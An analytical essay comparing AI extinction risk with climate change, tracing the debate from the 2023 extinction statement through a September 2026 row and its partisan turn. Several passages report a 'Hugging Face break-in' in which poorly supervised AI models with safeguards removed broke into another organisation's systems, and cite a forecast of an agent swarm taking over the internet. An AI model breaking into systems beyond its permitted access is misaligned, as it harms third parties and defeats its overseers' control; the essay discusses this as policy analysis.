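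In *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, gave reasons for using nuclear war and pandemics as examples. He wanted AI researchers to have the conversations that nuclear scientists had before the atomic bomb, and he thought the world's cooperation on nuclear war showed what was possible. He saw pandemics as a warning about timing, since the public had hardly thought about them before COVID-19.

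Hendrycks did not say there why the statement left out climate change. One likely reason is that few researchers expect climate change to kill everyone. John Halstead put the indirect risk of an existential catastrophe from it at about 1 in 100,000 and struggled to get his figure above 1 in 1,000, according to *Summary of John Halstead’s Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change*. But the statement describes its two examples only as "societal-scale risks", and climate change is surely one of those. Tactics may have mattered too. Some supporters thought naming climate change would put off both American conservatives, who might take AI risk for another liberal cause, and liberals, who might feel the statement belittled climate change. Others thought leaving it out was the bigger mistake.

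The Center for AI Safety did not object to the climate comparison as such. Soon afterwards, its *AI Safety Newsletter #9* grouped climate change with traffic jams and overfishing to explain why AI companies race one another even though all of them might prefer to slow down. This use of the comparison doesn't require anyone to decide which danger is worse.

Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the statement, had compared the two dangers earlier that May. He told Reuters that climate change was a huge risk which he wouldn't like to "devalue", but that AI "might end up being more urgent". In The Star's *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'* (2023), he explained that it is easy to recommend a remedy for climate change because "you just stop burning carbon". Fortune quotes him as saying of AI that "it's not at all clear what you should do".

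The lack of a known remedy for AI risk is a good reason to fund research on AI safety. It is a weaker reason to call AI more urgent overall, because governments have known the remedy for climate change for decades and still haven't carried it out.

The day after the statement appeared, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan replied in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. They pointed out that COVID-19 was still spreading, the war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, and catastrophic climate change had very likely begun. They also distrusted the signatories, whose companies would gain power from the regulations they proposed.

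### A contest for attention in September 2026

The argument became much louder in early September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to slow down. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since about the summer, and that the Hugging Face break-in had shown him what a more capable swarm of misaligned agents might do.

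Amodei proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, as supervisors sometimes do in banks. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. He did not want to halt training, and he still thought the pause some people had demanded in 2023 made little sense. He believed the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about these dangers, and compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

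Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported him. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold China back, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

Some climate advocates feared that world leaders would neglect global warming when they met at the United Nations later that month. In *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026), a New York Times article that The Star reprinted, Chico Harlan asks whether AI has overtaken climate change as a danger to humanity. He notes that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, were due to meet and would probably discuss AI safety but not the climate, though their countries emit the most greenhouse gases. This is poor evidence that AI had pushed climate change off the agenda, because Trump calls climate change a hoax and was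 unlikely to raise it even without AI.

The experts in the article disagree partly because they are measuring different things. Toby Ord thinks AI is the greater threat to humanity's survival. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 10 for AI and 1 in 1,000 for climate change. Leah Stokes, an environmental policy researcher at the University of California, Santa Barbara, had written the week before that AI was taking up everyone's attention while climate change was already killing people. She cited that summer's heatwaves in Europe and a disaster in Nepal in August.

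Seth Baum, who runs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, described a slower path to disaster in which people automate one process after another until everything runs by itself, and then something goes wrong. Baum also observed, about the climate, that people get used to whatever happens gradually. This applies equally to Baum's account of AI.

Ord and Stokes could agree on every fact about the climate and still rank the two dangers differently. Suppose that climate change kills 500,000 people a year over the next decade, or 5 million in all. With about 8 billion people alive, a chance *p* that AI kills everyone in the same decade amounts to 8 billion × *p* expected deaths. The two dangers are equal by this measure when

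*p* = 5 million / 8 billion = 1 in 1,600.

At Coxon's estimate of 10%, the expected deaths from AI are 800 million, which is 160 times the figure for climate change. At 1 in 100,000, they are 80,000. The ranking therefore depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody knows how to measure. Counting people born later complicates the ranking further, because this decade's emissions will keep doing harm and extinction would leave no later generations. Even a reliable ranking wouldn't show where another billion dollars or another week of diplomacy would do more good.

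### Whether AI gets too little of the effort

Some advocates use the comparison to argue that AI risk is neglected. Chatonsky's *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?* (2026) lists what the world has put in place for climate change over forty years, including the IPCC, the Paris Agreement, hundreds of billions of dollars in spending, and mandatory climate disclosures for Australian listed companies. For loss of control over AI, Chatonsky finds a few underfunded safety institutes, some voluntary commitments, and a community of alignment researchers who would fit in one conference hall. Chatonsky, an Australian company director who invests in AI, wants governments to treat climate change as the "urgent certainty" and work on AI risk as a bet on preventing the worst irreversible outcome.

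The spending gap is real, but it is a poor measure of neglect. Climate policy is expensive because it means replacing power stations, cars and boilers, mostly with equipment that people would have had to buy in some form anyway. AI safety needs researchers, computing power and inspectors. Second Thoughts' spring 2023 blog post *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* describes the expected cost as trivial in comparison. A better test would be whether good safety research goes unfunded, or whether companies release models that nobody has had time to examine. Amodei suggests in his essay that the second is a serious problem, and more money alone wouldn't solve it.

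Chatonsky's main proposal is a UN-sponsored panel on AI, modelled on the IPCC, that would report every six months. The UN already had a similar panel by then, but it reports once a year.

The newsletter writer Jack Hopkins (2026) argues in *We Know How to Stop Climate Change and Won’t* that the real difference between the two dangers is time, because AI is developing faster than laws and institutions can follow. He considers comparing their size a waste of time. Hopkins calls climate change a failure of will and AI a failure of knowledge, and says that only the failure of will responds to pressure.

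AI, like climate change, involves a failure of will, so public pressure can help with both. If pressure can overcome unwillingness but not ignorance, public attention would seem to do more good for the climate, because protest can't solve the alignment problem. But voters can press governments to slow the AI companies down while researchers look for a solution.

### Whether a speculative danger displaces a present one

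Climate writers have mostly drawn the opposite conclusion. *The Catastrophe We Prefer to Imagine* (Prideaux, 2026) describes a gathering of neighbours in the weeks after floods in Nepal. Some had called people they knew there and got no answer. Others huddled round a phone and talked excitedly about a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years. Bhattacharya and Bera, who write a climate newsletter for the Indian newspaper Mint, find such percentages unscientific but still think people should take them seriously.

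Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026), in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, make the fullest argument for putting the climate first. The good news, in their view, is that any rational estimate of the chance of an AI apocalypse should be tiny, because the fear depends on companies soon building AGI, which nobody knows how to do. If companies knew how, "they would have done so already". The six researchers are answering a paper in which Alan Chan and others, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, predict that AI research will be fully automated by 2028. They reply that progress could stall for lack of better hardware, better data or a new discovery in cognitive science. The bad news is that climate change is itself an existential risk, and warming could reach 2.8°C by the end of the century.

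Their reply to Chan and colleagues gives good reason to doubt any particular date, but it doesn't show that the risk is tiny. Evolution produced human intelligence without a plan, and engineers trained today's models without being able to predict most of their abilities. If nobody knows how to reach AGI, nobody knows how long it will take. By November 2026 there was also some evidence against their view, since Anthropic had estimated that its models led about a quarter of its research and development in August.

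Hattiangadi and colleagues are more persuasive about the Hugging Face break-in, where they object to describing the models as rogue employees. They hold OpenAI fully responsible because it had trained the models to be persistent, removed many of their safeguards, set them tasks that seemed impossible, and left them running for weeks with poor supervision. They seem right about who is to blame, but that isn't very comforting, because poor supervision by companies is one of the main ways people could lose control of AI systems.

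They also hold the two dangers to different standards. Katherine Richardson, a professor at the University of Copenhagen who studies the limits of the Earth's systems, told Harlan that civilisation developed within a narrow range of temperatures and that nobody knows whether people could thrive in a world two or three degrees warmer. This is a serious argument for caution, and Halstead's estimate of 1 in 100,000 may be too confident. But someone who accepts this argument can't also treat ignorance about AI as a reason not to worry.

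There is little evidence on whether attention to AI takes attention away from the climate. In their experiments, Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that reading about extinction made people worry less about AI's present harms, but they didn't ask about the climate. Prideaux's neighbours might have paid no more attention to Nepal without the phone, since distant floods often fade from the news within days. Hattiangadi and colleagues make one complaint that doesn't depend on which danger is greater. They say data centres will burn more fossil fuel, which would be a problem even if AI were perfectly controllable.

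### Whether AI alarm repeats environmentalists' mistakes

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026) takes its title from the common shorthand for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Its two writers have long criticized what they call the environmental movement's apocalypticism, and say they have no special expertise in AI. By their account, experience has taught them to check the steps by which a disaster is supposed to happen and the assumptions behind any precise-looking number. When they do, they usually find that new risks are more like old ones than people admit, and that remedies are more readily available.

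They apply the method to a 2025 study of extinction scenarios by RAND, an American research institute. RAND ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few working warheads, but found it plausible that an AI could secretly produce enough potent greenhouse gas to make the planet uninhabitable. The writers ask why an AI that could take over so much industry without anyone noticing couldn't also build more warheads. They conclude that extinction is the wrong standard anyway, because a nuclear war that killed a billion people would be bad enough. They would rather governments concentrated on how people might misuse AI.

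That advice is sensible, but the writers are less convincing when they call misalignment an incoherent idea because people apply the word both to a model that obeys a request for a bioweapon and to one that disobeys an instruction. The two cases involve different people's wishes. A model that helps a terrorist does what the terrorist wants, against the wishes of its developer and everybody else. People disagree about values, but nobody at OpenAI wanted its models to break into Hugging Face. The writers also compare such tests to flights of prototype aircraft, which engineers push to extremes to see what breaks. But test pilots usually fly where a crash won't hurt people on the ground, whereas the models in these incidents broke into other organisations' real systems.

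Environmental warnings have a mixed record. Some predictions of ecological collapse have failed, but Yandell Henderson was right about leaded petrol, Exxon's scientists forecast warming accurately, and the ozone layer is recovering partly because governments believed the chemists. People who remember only the failures will conclude that alarm is usually mistaken. A warning can also look mistaken afterwards if people act on it and the disaster doesn't happen.

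### Advice from climate campaigners

*Notes from the other existential risk* (2026), written by a campaigner who has spent most of a career on climate change, offers AI campaigners five practical lessons. The first concerns deadlines. The 1.5°C target helped advocates hold governments to account, but many people came to see it as a cliff edge, which the science never supported. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, the movement had to explain hastily that it hadn't lost.

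The campaigner sees a similar fixation in arguments about when AGI will arrive. Warnings about AI now include dates too. Amodei estimated that a swarm of agents could take over the internet in six to twelve months, but he did not predict that one would. If September 2027 passes without a takeover, few of his opponents will remember that distinction.

The second lesson is that preparing for harm doesn't mean giving up on preventing it. In 1992 Al Gore called the belief that people can adapt to almost anything "a kind of laziness", and though he later changed his mind, adaptation stayed underfunded for decades. For AI, adaptation could mean making sure hospitals can still treat patients when their software fails. Adaptation works well against misuse and accidents, but less well against a permanent loss of control, because people would no longer be able to adapt.

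Third, the campaigner warns against writing off China, which helped wreck the Copenhagen climate summit in 2009 and now makes more than 80% of the world's solar panels. That change is encouraging, but China makes money from solar panels whether or not anyone else cuts emissions, while restraint in AI yields no comparable product to sell. Amodei calls for coordination and also supports keeping advanced chips out of China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

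The campaigner also regrets that the climate movement relied so much on frightening facts, which left many people feeling helpless, and that it expected so much from crises. Floods and hurricanes rarely changed policy by themselves. To explain this, the essay cites the writer Roman Krznaric, who argues that rapid change requires a crisis, a disruptive movement and ready ideas at the same time. AI safety has plenty of policy proposals and has had something like a crisis in the Hugging Face break-in, but it has no mass movement.

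Second Thoughts had recommended patience three years earlier. In 1975 solar panels cost about 400 times what they cost in 2023, and a law like the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which provided hundreds of billions of dollars for clean energy, would have been unthinkable. Many of the Act's details came from organisations that had spent years working out policies and getting to know politicians. The post advises AI campaigners to build such organisations before they know exactly what to ask for, and to look for small early victories. It also recommends forming one broad coalition, noting that climate activists don't found separate groups to fight sea-level rise and heatwaves.

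That law is now a less encouraging example, because Congress cut short many of its tax credits in 2025. Patience also makes sense only if there is time. It was reasonable to write "We still have time to prepare" in spring 2023, but if Amodei is right about the next year, only organisations that already exist can help. A broad coalition may be hard to build too, because some of the people best placed to join it, such as Stokes and Prideaux, see talk of an AI apocalypse as competition.

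### How the comparison became partisan

On Monday 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's essay, Trump published a series of posts calling the danger from AI a hoax. Basu (2026) wrote in Axios's *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump had recast the debate in starkly personal terms. In posts quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Will be bigger than internet’*, Trump claimed that people who warn about AI and object to data centres are "the same people" who had said climate change would end the world. In another post, quoted in indy100's *Trump calls AI concerns a 'hoax'*, he blamed Democrats and likened the "hoax" to "their Global Warming Scam". Outlook India's *'Russia, Russia, Russia' Hoax* reports that worry about AI had contributed to a fall in stock markets and that data centres had become an issue in the November elections.

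Trump's claim about "the same people" is largely wrong, as that autumn's quarrel shows. Stokes, Prideaux and Hattiangadi's group are alarmed about the climate but either doubt the danger from AI or resent the attention it gets. Musk, who wants AI development to slow down, had spent heavily to get Trump elected in 2024.

Some supporters of the 2023 statement feared that mentioning climate change would turn AI into a left-wing cause. They were right that the association could be used against them, but leaving it out gave them no lasting protection, because opponents could still make the connection themselves. How much damage this did is unknown. The focus groups in which conservatives found catastrophic risk plausible took place in July and August, before Trump's posts.

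In Congress the comparison is mostly implicit. The day after the posts, House Speaker Mike Johnson explained what Trump meant by a hoax. Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* quotes him as saying "We've all seen this movie before" and describing a media frenzy in which everyone hears that they will be dead in ten years. Johnson may well have had climate change in mind, but he didn't name it in those remarks, and he was defending the president rather than opposing a bill.

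Clear cases of legislators citing climate change for or against a particular AI bill are hard to find. That could change, since Senator Bernie Sanders, one of the best-known advocates of strong climate policy, introduced a bill with Representative Greg Casar in September to ban superintelligence. When Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, the senators compared AI to the printing press, the atomic bomb and social media. Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the hearing, said that Congress had failed to respond adequately to social media and should not repeat the mistake. The social media comparison has an advantage over climate change in winning votes, because politicians in both parties are angry with social media companies.
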